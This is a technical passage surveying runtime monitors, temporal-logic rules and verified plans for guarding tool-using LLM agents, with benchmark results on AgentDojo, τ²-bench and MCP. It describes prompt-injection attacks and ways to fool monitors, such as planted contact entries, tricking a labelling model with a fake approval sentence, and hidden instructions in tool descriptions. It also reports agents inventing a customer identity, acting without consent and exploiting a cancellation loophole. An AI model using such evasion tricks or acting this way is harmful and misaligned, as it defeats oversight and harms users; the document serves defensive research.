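Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor sees only the steps taken so far in a single run. If those steps already violate the policy, the monitor must stop the run, even if a later step could have repaired the violation, because the run may end before that step. It must also stop every violating run after finitely many steps. Every run that violates a policy enforceable in this way therefore has a finite beginning that no later steps can make compliant, which makes the policy a safety property.

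One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A two-state automaton can enforce this rule. Another example is a rule that once a customer has paid, a shop may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce this too, but the shop can comply by doing nothing. The monitor cannot guarantee that the shop eventually delivers, because that is a liveness property.

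Even some safety properties are ones a monitor cannot enforce. It cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds, for example, because it cannot stop the clock. Other policies require comparing runs. Whether a confidential file influences a message depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, and the monitor never sees that other run. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as the email assistant's rule on sending after reading both a stranger's mail and a confidential file.

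Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Suppose an agent that changes customer records must eventually write an audit entry. A monitor that can only stop the run cannot enforce this, because the changes come before the entry. An edit automaton can hold the changes back while reporting to the agent that they succeeded, then release everything when the agent writes the entry. If the agent never writes it, no change reaches the database, and the rule is satisfied because there is nothing to audit.

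Edit automata can therefore enforce some "eventually" rules, but here only by blocking all effects until the agent has complied. They cannot make a stalled agent finish its task. Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program then waits for the reply. Many of an agent's tool calls have the same limitation, because the agent needs real data from outside to choose its next step.

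### Replaying AgentDojo and STAC

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor, to test how well temporal rules detect attacks. Some of the recordings came from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT. The main AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and cover 123 benign runs and 6,680 runs under attack. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of those 6,680 runs. Another 483 recordings came from STAC, a collection of attacks that split a harmful job into tool calls that each look harmless.

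MonPoly reads rules in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that a rule can contain variables for data, like s in the erasure rule. "Metric" means that it can set time limits. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action. The rule for deletions is:

```
for every a:   G ( destructive(a) → once approved(a) )
```

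The other four classes cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections, and controlling devices or changing settings. A script sorts tools into these classes by keywords in their names. For example, it reduces a STAC run with the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete` to "approval, destructive", which satisfies the rule. The reduced trace does not record what the approval was for, so a single approval covers every later risky action in the run, including a payment.

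MonPoly raised an alarm in 347 of the 483 STAC runs (71.8 per cent), 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1 per cent) and 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3 per cent). At these rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the rest were benign, only about one alarm in 42 would come from an attack. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

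Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. The rule "no risky action without approval" therefore reduces to "no risky action", and a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking environment, where legitimate tasks also involve payments, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of benign runs.

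The researchers also report that in 52.4 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call. This figure may overstate how much warning the monitor gives, because an alarm anywhere in the run counts, so some early alarms may concern a payment the user had asked for.

The keywords also caused errors. The script originally treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. Because those letters appear in `invite_user_to_slack`, it counted inviting someone to a chat as an approval, which suppressed every later alarm in that run. Correcting this raised detection in the chat setting from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent.

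### Where the payee came from

History matters more in rules that follow data. Kekatos and colleagues describe two bank runs with the same three calls: `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a malicious email. A rule about the payee's origin can tell the two apart:

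```
alarm if:   transfer(p)  and not  once known_payee(p)
```

A payee counts as known if an earlier message listed the account number in a field for senders or recipients. A similar rule for the office setting raises an alarm when the agent emails an address that no earlier tool result listed as a contact. The table compares both rules with the general rules for the same kinds of action.

| Setting | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
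|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Bank | payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office | sending data out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office | email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The benign samples are small, with 25 runs for the bank and 46 for the office. Across all the models in AgentDojo's recordings, the new rules removed false alarms in 75 of 700 benign bank runs and 37 of 1,376 benign office runs. They could not have added any, because they raise an alarm only where the general rule does too. When the researchers combined both new rules with the remaining general ones, the share of benign runs flagged across all four AgentDojo settings fell only from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent.

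An attacker can also deceive the monitor. The researchers added one line to each flagged run that presented the attacker's account or address as a normal entry in a list. This suppressed 94 per cent of the alarms about payees and 99 per cent of those about email addresses. They then changed the rules to accept an entry only if it came in response to a lookup by the agent, and none of the planted lines worked. On the recordings without planted lines, the repaired rules flagged exactly as many attacks and benign runs as the original rules, so testing on those recordings alone would not have revealed the weakness.

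The repaired rules still accept whatever a genuine lookup returns, which an attacker could exploit in ways that AgentDojo's attackers do not. In the office setting, the sender of an email counts as a known contact, so an attacker could send the malicious email from the address meant to receive the stolen data. When the agent reads its inbox, the monitor would add that address to its known contacts. In the banking setting, a one-cent payment to the victim could put the attacker's account into the transaction history.

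Most of the history that temporal rules need is missing from the recordings. None of them include event times, so the researchers could test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. In one log, a user's consent to a data export lasts 24 hours, and MonPoly accepts an export after 12 hours and rejects one after 48. AgentDojo has no approvals because its users write one message at the start and never reply. In τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop tasks with longer conversations, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs include explicit permission before the agent changes something. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so researchers cannot use it to measure how many attacks an approval rule would catch.

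Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve facts about every event, including its time, its session, the approval it relies on, and the source of its data. A harness has all of these facts when it executes a call.

### A solver query for each decision

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to follow values from one call to another. Its monitor enforces the written instructions in "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. In the main example, an agent processing dashcam video for a self-driving car estimates the camera's motion and uses this estimate, M, to pick out moving objects. One rule requires the agent to validate any such intermediate result before using it. The agent validates only its final output, so every call looks normal although the agent never checked M.

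VIGIL turns the trace into facts, such as "event 3 produced M" and "event 5 uses M". It turns the rule into a condition for each event. For event 5, some earlier event must have validated the value it uses. The solver tests whether the facts and conditions can all be true. They cannot, because no earlier event validated M, and the solver identifies the condition for event 5 as the source of the contradiction. The harness can then block that call.

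VIGIL checks only the run so far, because the facts fix every value, whereas Cedar Analysis covers every possible request. Some of VIGIL's rules require a later step, such as a repair after every failure. VIGIL can check these rules only when the run ends, which is too late to block any calls.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs that they had labelled by hand. VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and raised false alarms in 8 of 80 benign runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged each whole trace without formal rules, detected 48 violations and raised 5 false alarms. On AgentDojo, where a single call often reveals the violation, the two performed almost equally.

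In one of the violations VIGIL missed, a script wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The monitor detected only the call that started the script. One false alarm came from the language model that translates the skill's instructions into rules. The instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the model left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment's time.

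### When a language model judges part of a rule

VIGIL uses a language model to write rules and ordinary code to evaluate them. Other monitors use a learned component in the evaluation itself. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts. The policy lists the permitted sequences of calls, and it can include questions for another language model, the judge. For the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", a simplified policy is:

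```
read_file("notes.md") as notes,  then
send_email(to = "alice@corp.com", body = b)
    if judge("Is b a faithful summary of notes?") = yes
```

Let D stand for the fixed conditions, here the order of the calls, the file and the recipient, and J for a "yes" from the judge. Sapien allows the email only if D and J both hold. If text planted in the notes fools the judge, D must still hold, so the agent can send only one email, to Alice, after reading the file. Nothing limits what that email contains. Any safety property that follows from D alone therefore holds whatever the judge answers. A rule that allowed a call if D *or* J held would not guarantee this, because a fooled judge could then permit any call.

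A modeller can treat the judge like the user in the email assistant, allowing both "yes" and "no" at every step, so that no proof relies on the judge. Tiffany and colleagues applied the same idea in their evaluation by assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent and that every judge answered "yes". Depending on which language model generated the policies, Sapien still blocked 93.2 to 95.2 per cent of 949 AgentDojo attacks, compared with 82.7 to 86.8 per cent for a simple list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, it blocked 64.6 per cent of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4 per cent for the list. On each benchmark, more than 80 per cent of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, such as the content of a message or file.

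These figures rest only partly on proof. An attack that needs a tool the policy forbids cannot succeed. In the other cases, the researchers replayed known attacks, had an AI agent search for a permitted sequence that achieved the attacker's goal, and judged the remaining cases by hand.

The evaluation also assumes that the language model writing the policy is not compromised. Like CaMeL's planner, that model normally reads no untrusted text. However, for a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien writes further rules from the list once the agent has fetched it, so anyone who can edit the list can influence those rules.

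The erasure rule depends much more on its learned part. If software has to recognise personal data in free text, `mentions(s)` is only as reliable as that software. With perfect recognition, the monitor of Kahani and colleagues let no violation through. When they randomly hid 10 per cent of the labels for personal data, up to 12 per cent of violations in an attack category got past it, and with half the labels hidden, up to 60 per cent did. A real attacker could get more violations through than random hiding did by looking for wordings that the software misses. If the software misses every mention, the rule guarantees nothing, because it has no fixed conditions like Sapien's that would still apply.

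A wrong label can also affect later decisions. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), a language model labels events and ordinary code checks their order against an LTL formula. Even small models used this way matched or exceeded leading models that judged the whole record themselves. One sample rule forbids transactions above 10,000 dollars without human authorisation. If the labelling model decides whether authorisation has taken place, a planted sentence such as "the manager has approved this" could make it record an authorisation that never happened, and the code would then correctly apply the rule and allow the transaction. Kahani and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem for consent, which it accepts only from the application's opt-in mechanism, never from a claim in the conversation.

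## Soteria: a proved plan with a monitor behind it

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent has to find another way to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on τ-bench. Two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks three times under each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the simplest design, the harness executed every call the model proposed. In the other two, a verifier first accepted or rejected each call, and in one of these the verifier's instructions included the company's policy.

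The verifier was weaker than an ordinary monitor. It was the same language model in another role, and if it rejected three proposals in a row, the harness executed the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues report that it intercepted up to 94.1 per cent of forbidden proposals, yet hardly any run ended both correctly and safely:

| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
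|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

This is the experiment with invented user identifiers that Dantas and colleagues list in their survey as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The table doesn't support that, because safe success was already close to zero without a verifier and rose slightly with one in three of the four settings. The verifier did clearly increase token use, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8 per run. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence "Very Low", the lowest of their four grades, because it comes from a single study in one narrow domain and the headline figures have no confidence intervals.

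The verifier's rejections were probably not the main reason agents failed tasks. In the designs with a verifier, agents completed only 21.3 per cent of tasks when they had no rejections or tool errors, compared with 18.7 per cent when they had rejections but no tool errors. The verifier also missed many violations. Nearly all the shop tasks that GPT-OSS-20B completed under it involved a violation, usually an invented identifier, and forced acceptances were too rare to explain this. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test shop accepted this, and the run got full marks on the benchmark.

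Gates made of ordinary code do better. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested one with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the gate gave no reason for a denial. When the gate named the broken rule and added a hint, success was 70.9 per cent, and the remaining drop could be due to chance. Agents later carried out only 5.5 per cent of denied actions in a permitted way without this feedback and 9.1 per cent with it, but many of the denied actions should never have happened in any form.

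Blocking can even raise task success. The airline booking system in τ²-bench does not check its own cancellation rules (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026), so a forbidden cancellation goes through and leaves the database in the wrong final state. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse, and in those a block helps it reach the right result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a few small Python checks raised task success for this reason.

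A gate needs the right facts, though. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found forbidden changes in 11.1 per cent of τ²-bench runs without gates and no significant reduction with them. In the runs that Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

In the other 26 airline tasks, the agent has to change something, so blocking an action is useful only if the agent then finds a permitted way to make the change. Soteria gives the agent a plan that includes one.

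### A cancellation plan with a missing check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a plan before it calls any tool, then tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules. CaMeLoT also checks plans in advance, but it lists a finite number of states, whereas Soteria reasons with formulas about data.

The rules are either tool contracts or policy rules. A tool contract has a precondition on the tool's arguments and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. A policy rule constrains the sequence of calls and the data that passes between them.

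The plan is a guarded transition system. Like an LTS, it has states and steps, and each step makes at most one tool call. It also has variables that store results, and a guard can test their values. He and colleagues use a request to cancel reservation RES123 as an example. In simplified form, the planner's first attempt is:

```
LOOKUP       —resv = get_reservation(rid)→            CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE    —hrs = hours_between(resv.booked, now)→  CHECK_RULES
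CHECK_RULES  —[hrs ≤ 24]→                             DO_CANCEL
CHECK_RULES  —[hrs > 24]→                             NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL    —cancel(rid)→                            DONE
```

The plan applies the rule that a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but it omits the rule that the agent must first check that no flight in the reservation has been flown.

Listing every situation this plan can reach is impossible, because `rid`, `resv` and `hrs` can take unlimited values. The verifier instead attaches a formula to each plan state, describing all the values the variables can have there:

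| State | What the formula says |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | `rid` is a valid reservation number |
| CHECK_AGE | the same, and `resv` is a possible result of looking up `rid` |
| CHECK_RULES | the same, and `hrs` is a possible result of the time calculation |
| DO_CANCEL | everything at CHECK_RULES, and `hrs` ≤ 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | everything at CHECK_RULES, and `hrs` > 24 |

To get the formula for the next state, the verifier takes the current one and adds the guard and the postcondition of the tool call:

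formula(next) = formula(current) and guard and postcondition

If several steps lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or". A handful of formulas then covers every reservation and every booking time.

### Three proofs about the plan

Soteria passes its proof tasks to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that relies on a solver.

To verify tool contracts, Dafny must show that the formula before each call implies the tool's precondition. In the example, the facts known at DO_CANCEL must together imply that `cancel` accepts the arguments.

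The next proof shows that the plan cannot get stuck. At each state, some values must satisfy the formula, or the plan has a branch that can never run. The formula must also imply that at least one guard is true. This holds at CHECK_RULES because every number is either at most 24 or greater than 24. If the planner had written `hrs < 24` and `hrs > 24`, the plan would get stuck at exactly 24 hours, and the solver would find the error.

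For policy rules, the verifier adds a log to the formal model, with the step number, arguments and result of each relevant call. The log exists only for the proof, like the fact r in the email assistant. At every end state of the plan, Dafny has to prove:

```
for every cancellation c in the log,
there is a flown-status check f in the log with
    f.step < c.step   and   f.rid = c.rid   and   f.result = true
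```

At DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no check, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs and reports the violated rule to the planner.

To repair the plan, the planner could insert these steps between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE:

```
CHECK_FLOWN   —ok = no_flights_flown(rid)→  FLOWN_RESULT
FLOWN_RESULT  —[ok = true]→                 CHECK_AGE
FLOWN_RESULT  —[ok = false]→                NOT_PERMITTED
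```

The plan must call the check and test its answer. Without the test, the formula at DO_CANCEL would allow `ok` to be false, and Dafny could not prove the rule's last condition. CaMeLoT drops such conditions, so it accepts a plan that isolates a computer regardless of the response team's answer. Soteria also compares the reservation numbers, so a check on a different booking doesn't count.

The verifier also records which tool results went into each variable, so a rule can require that a refund amount come from the reservation record. Passing this check proves only that the amount depends on the record, so a refund of ten times the recorded ticket price would also pass.

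Soteria rejects plans with cycles because it has to process the states in order. Dafny may also fail to find a proof for a correct plan within its limit of ten seconds per state. The three proofs do not show that the plan does what the user asked, since a plan that looks up the reservation and then halts would pass all of them.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The verifier treats each sub-plan as a tool with a contract and ignores its internal steps. In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a fully verified plan within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans.

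### When the model leaves the plan

Soteria still needs a monitor for two reasons. If no plan passes every proof within the retry limit, Soteria continues with the best plan it has. Also, the language model that carries out the plan receives it only as guidance and can call any tool.

Like the monitors tested on recorded attacks, this one checks each proposed call against the trace so far, and it needs no solver. In the example, if the model looks up the reservation and goes straight to `cancel`, the monitor blocks the call and reports which check is missing. The model can then make the check and try again.

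The plan helps the model decide what to do after a call is blocked. Soteria presents the plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results rule them out. For instance, if the time calculation returns 26 hours, Soteria removes the branch that leads to the cancellation, leaving only the refusal. A strict mode permits only the plan's next steps, which can be too restrictive. If a customer who is cancelling one reservation also asks about another, strict mode blocks the extra lookup even though it is harmless, while the guided mode allows it.

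Sankar and colleagues have tried a different response to blocked calls. Their software searches for a small change to the call, such as refunding to the original payment method, and proves that the policy permits the changed call. It found a permitted change for 88 of 252 denials caused by wrong arguments, typically in two milliseconds. They ran the search only on recorded denials, so its effect on a working agent is unknown.

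Because the monitor checks every call, the safety rules hold whatever the language model proposes, with or without a proved plan. This guarantee does not extend to rules that require a later step, such as Soteria's rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A verified plan includes that read on every path to completion, but in guided mode the model can leave the plan and stop early. The monitor detects the missing read only at the end of the task, when the file has already changed. Only strict mode keeps the model to the plan, and even then the model may stall before the read.

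### A perfect score on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 shop tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, using four models. They compared it with an agent without guardrails, a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), and two rule-based monitors (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). Conformance is the share of tasks in which no call broke a rule, and success is the share in which the agent also completed the task.

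Soteria reached 100 per cent conformance with every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93 per cent. Its success rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best baseline's. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4-mini and for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested.

| Benchmark and model | No guardrail: completed | No guardrail: success | Best baseline: success | Soteria: success |
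|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline, Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop, GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Shop, Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon, GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that there is no need to trade usefulness for safety. The airline and shop results support this, but on Toolathlon, Opus completed 30.2 per cent of tasks without guardrails and 18.6 per cent with Soteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 16.3 to 9.3 per cent. Soteria still has the higher success rate on Toolathlon because that rate excludes every run that broke a rule. The most common violation was writing a file without reading the folder first or checking the file afterwards, so an operator who doesn't care about those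 precautions would prefer the unguarded agent.

Planning also makes conversations more expensive, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without guardrails. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

### What the rules leave out

The perfect conformance score is less informative than it looks, because He and colleagues measured violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. For safety rules, a score below 100 per cent would have meant a bug. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) instead counted violations on τ²-bench with a separate reference set of rules. Their gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop.

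A language model drafted Soteria's rules, and people then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. Such review is necessary. In work by Yu and colleagues, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the authentication tools, so no conversation could proceed. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones.

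The 98 published rules still have some gaps. The shop rules require the agent to look up the customer by email, or by name and postcode, before it changes an order, but they don't require those details to come from the customer, so the "John Doe" lookup would count as authentication. The airline policy sets compensation at 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount in both cases.

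A larger omission is the customer's consent. The τ-bench policies require the agent to get an explicit "yes" before it makes an important change, but Soteria's rules cover only tool calls and their results, not the customer's confirmation. An agent could cancel an eligible reservation that the customer had only asked about and still score 100 per cent. Agents often make this mistake. Of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped on τ²-bench, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed.

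People may also disagree about what a policy forbids. In one of He and colleagues' unguarded runs, the agent upgraded a reservation to business class so it could cancel it. They call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but their own cancellation rule would allow it if, after the upgrade, the agent looked up the reservation again and checked that no flight had been flown. A similar trick is to upgrade a basic economy ticket, which customers cannot change, and then change the flights. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the benchmark's reference solution for one task does this. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, reports that the model lost marks for such upgrades because the graders expected a refusal. Claude stopped using the loophole once the policy explicitly stated the intent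 to rule out every route to a change.

The proofs also assume that the tool contracts are correct. The monitor compares each result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if they conflict, but by then the tool has already acted. The monitor cannot detect a wrong answer that the postcondition allows. If the flown-status check wrongly returns "true" and its contract requires only that the result be true or false, the cancellation goes ahead.

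### How much the plan contributes

He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks to measure the effect of each. The first row of the table comes from their main experiment.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
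| Plan with proof | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Plan with proof and sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| All of these and the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Two percentage points equal one task here, so the proof alone made almost no measurable difference. Even with the proof step, GPT-5.4-mini broke the rules 10 times and Gemini 24 times, either because the models left the plan or because some proofs had failed. The monitor brought the largest gain. Gemini completed 62 per cent of tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, so blocking removed the violations without reducing completion.

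The Soteria paper includes no test of the monitor without a plan, so it does not show how much the plan adds. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, using Soteria's rules translated into AgentSpec's format. AgentSpec had success rates of 50 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and 36 per cent with Gemini, but it let some violations through, so it did not enforce all the same rules. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget of three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

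The best evidence for the plan comes from Opus on the shop tasks. Without guardrails, it made the required kind of change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 of those tasks it handed the customer to a human instead. With Soteria it always made such a change. A monitor alone could not have done this, because it can only refuse calls. But the unguarded agent may have been unusually weak because the experiment ran the models at low reasoning effort. The software company Vellum lists a score of 91.9 per cent for Opus 4.6 on the τ²-bench shop tasks, above the 90.4 per cent it reached with Soteria. The set-ups differ, but the plan may partly have replaced reasoning that the model would have done at a higher effort setting.

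## The Model Context Protocol as a transition system

Soteria's proofs start from a fixed list of tools, each with a contract that people have reviewed. Many agents instead use tools on servers run by other people, who can add or change tools while an agent is connected. The usual standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now governs. Developers download its main software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

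### From a tool list to a tool call

A harness uses an MCP server in four steps:

1. The harness sends the request `tools/list`. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for the arguments.
2. The harness adds the definitions to the language model's context.
3. When the model proposes a call, the harness sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the arguments.
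4. The server runs its own code and returns a result, which joins the context.

The harness can also read data with `resources/read`. A server can request information from the user. It can also request that the agent's language model generate text, which MCP calls sampling.

A gateway can check the calls in step 3, as Amazon's AgentCore Policy does with Cedar rules. Since July 2026, calls over HTTP must name the tool in a header, so a gateway can decide without reading the message body. According to a preview on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, servers reject requests whose header and body disagree. Without this check, a call could name `search` in its header, pass the gateway, and then run `delete`.

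### Connections, knowledge and permissions

In April 2026, Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, proposed MCPShield, which describes MCP as an LTS. Each state has three parts, (C, K, P). C is the set of connections between agents and servers, K is the information available to each agent, and P is the set of permissions that agents hold. The labels fall into five groups:

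| Group | Requests |
|---|---|
| Discovery | `tools/list`, `resources/list` |
| Invocation | `tools/call` |
| Resource access | `resources/read` |
| Sampling | `sampling/createMessage` |
| Session management | `initialize`, `shutdown` |

Acharya and Gupta's definition gives no rules for which steps are possible in a given state or how a step changes that state, so a model checker has nothing to search yet. The state also doesn't include tool definitions, and no label represents a user approving a tool or a server changing one, although their first security property is about these events. A modeller would have to add the rules, the tool definitions and the missing labels.

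Some of the labels are already out of date because MCPShield follows the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 version removes sessions and the `initialize` request, and deprecates sampling, which will keep working for at least a year (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Servers still need to keep state between calls, even without sessions. For example, a shop's `create_basket` tool returns an identifier, called a handle, and the language model includes it in later calls such as `add_item`. A formal model of the current protocol would therefore have to record which parties have which handles.

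It would also have to allow for repeated calls. If a connection breaks before the response arrives, the harness has to send the call again as a new request, although the server may already have executed the first one. A user's confirmation is now sent inside the request it belongs to, so the repeated request can include the same confirmation. Unless the server records which confirmations have been used, the trace "approve, deploy, deploy" is possible again, even without an attacker.

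### Four properties

Acharya and Gupta define four security properties. A trust domain is a group of servers under a common policy, ℓ gives the security level of data or a domain, and ⊑ means "may flow to".

| Property | In symbols, simplified | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | defᵢ(t) = def_approved(t) at every call of t | A tool's definition is still the one the user approved |
| Data confinement | ℓ(d) ⊑ ℓ(D), or an authorised exception | Data d enters another domain D only if D's level is high enough |
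| Privilege boundedness | eff(a) ⊆ cap(a) ∩ ⋃ perm(t) | Agent a can do only what its own permissions and the declared permissions of its active tools both cover |
| Context isolation | Kᵢ(a) ∩ input(call to server j) = ∅ for i ≠ j | Nothing that agent a learned from server i appears in a call to server j, unless a policy allows it |

An agent can satisfy privilege boundedness and still read a file and then email it, if it holds both permissions and both tools declare them. The property is meant to prevent such attacks, which combine harmless calls. A different part of MCPShield could stop this one: a table that specifies, for each pair of tools, whether the second may follow the first. The table can ban `send_email` after `read_file`, but it can't lift the ban once the user has approved the message, because that depends on a third event.

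### The same definition with different code

The first of the paper's two theorems states that tool integrity is decidable. When the user approves a tool, the harness hashes the tool's definition, producing a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Before each call, it hashes the definition again and compares the two fingerprints.

The property covers every trace of the system, but the proof describes a check on one trace as it happens, so the theorem is about monitoring, not model checking. It is still useful, because if the harness blocks every call whose hash doesn't match, none of its runs can violate the property, whatever the language model outputs. Storing the whole definition and comparing the texts would also work, without assuming that nobody can find two definitions with the same hash.

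"Current definition" can only mean the definition the harness last fetched. MCP now lets a harness reuse a tool list for a period that the server sets, and a call contains only the tool's name and arguments. If the server changes a definition during that period, the harness compares the old text with itself and finds no difference.

Changed code is a bigger problem. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool, `write_file`, that is described as writing content to a file but whose code also reports the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics module. If the developer adds that report after the user has approved the tool, the definition doesn't change, so the hash still matches and tool integrity holds. Acharya and Gupta list this gap as an open problem.

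A matching hash also doesn't show that the definition was safe when it was approved. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the language model reads but the user usually doesn't see. Acharya and Gupta report that on the benchmark MCPTox, such attacks succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time against o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. If the hidden instructions are present at approval and never change, the hash check passes at every call.

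Remote attestation could help a client detect server code that has changed since it was analysed. The server's machine certifies which program it is running, and the client can compare that program with the analysed version. Adam and colleagues rely on attestation in their proposal, but it requires the operator's cooperation and does not cover other services that the program calls.

### Finitely many levels and unlimited text

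According to the second theorem, data confinement is decidable if there are finitely many trust domains and security levels. The proof consists of one remark, that one can build the product of the transition system and the levels. Agentproof searches a product of this kind, but its graphs are finite. MCPShield's transition system may be infinite, because each state includes K, everything an agent has learned, and K can contain any text.

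So the theorem needs a further assumption. An agent could store a program's working memory in K, run one step of the program with each call, and publish a restricted file if the program ever stops. This system can be described with only two domains and two levels. Deciding whether it satisfies data confinement means deciding whether the program stops, and no algorithm can do that for every program. The theorem is correct if the whole transition system is finite, a condition that Acharya and Gupta mention only for privilege boundedness and context isolation.

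A modeller can make the system finite by keeping only the highest level the agent has read so far. With a restricted payroll server and a public forum, two states remain:

- *public* —read payroll→ *restricted*
- *public* —post to forum→ *public*

The *restricted* state has no "post to forum" step, so the property holds. The agent also can't post anything after reading the payroll, even something harmless, just as the email assistant needs approval to confirm a lunch date.

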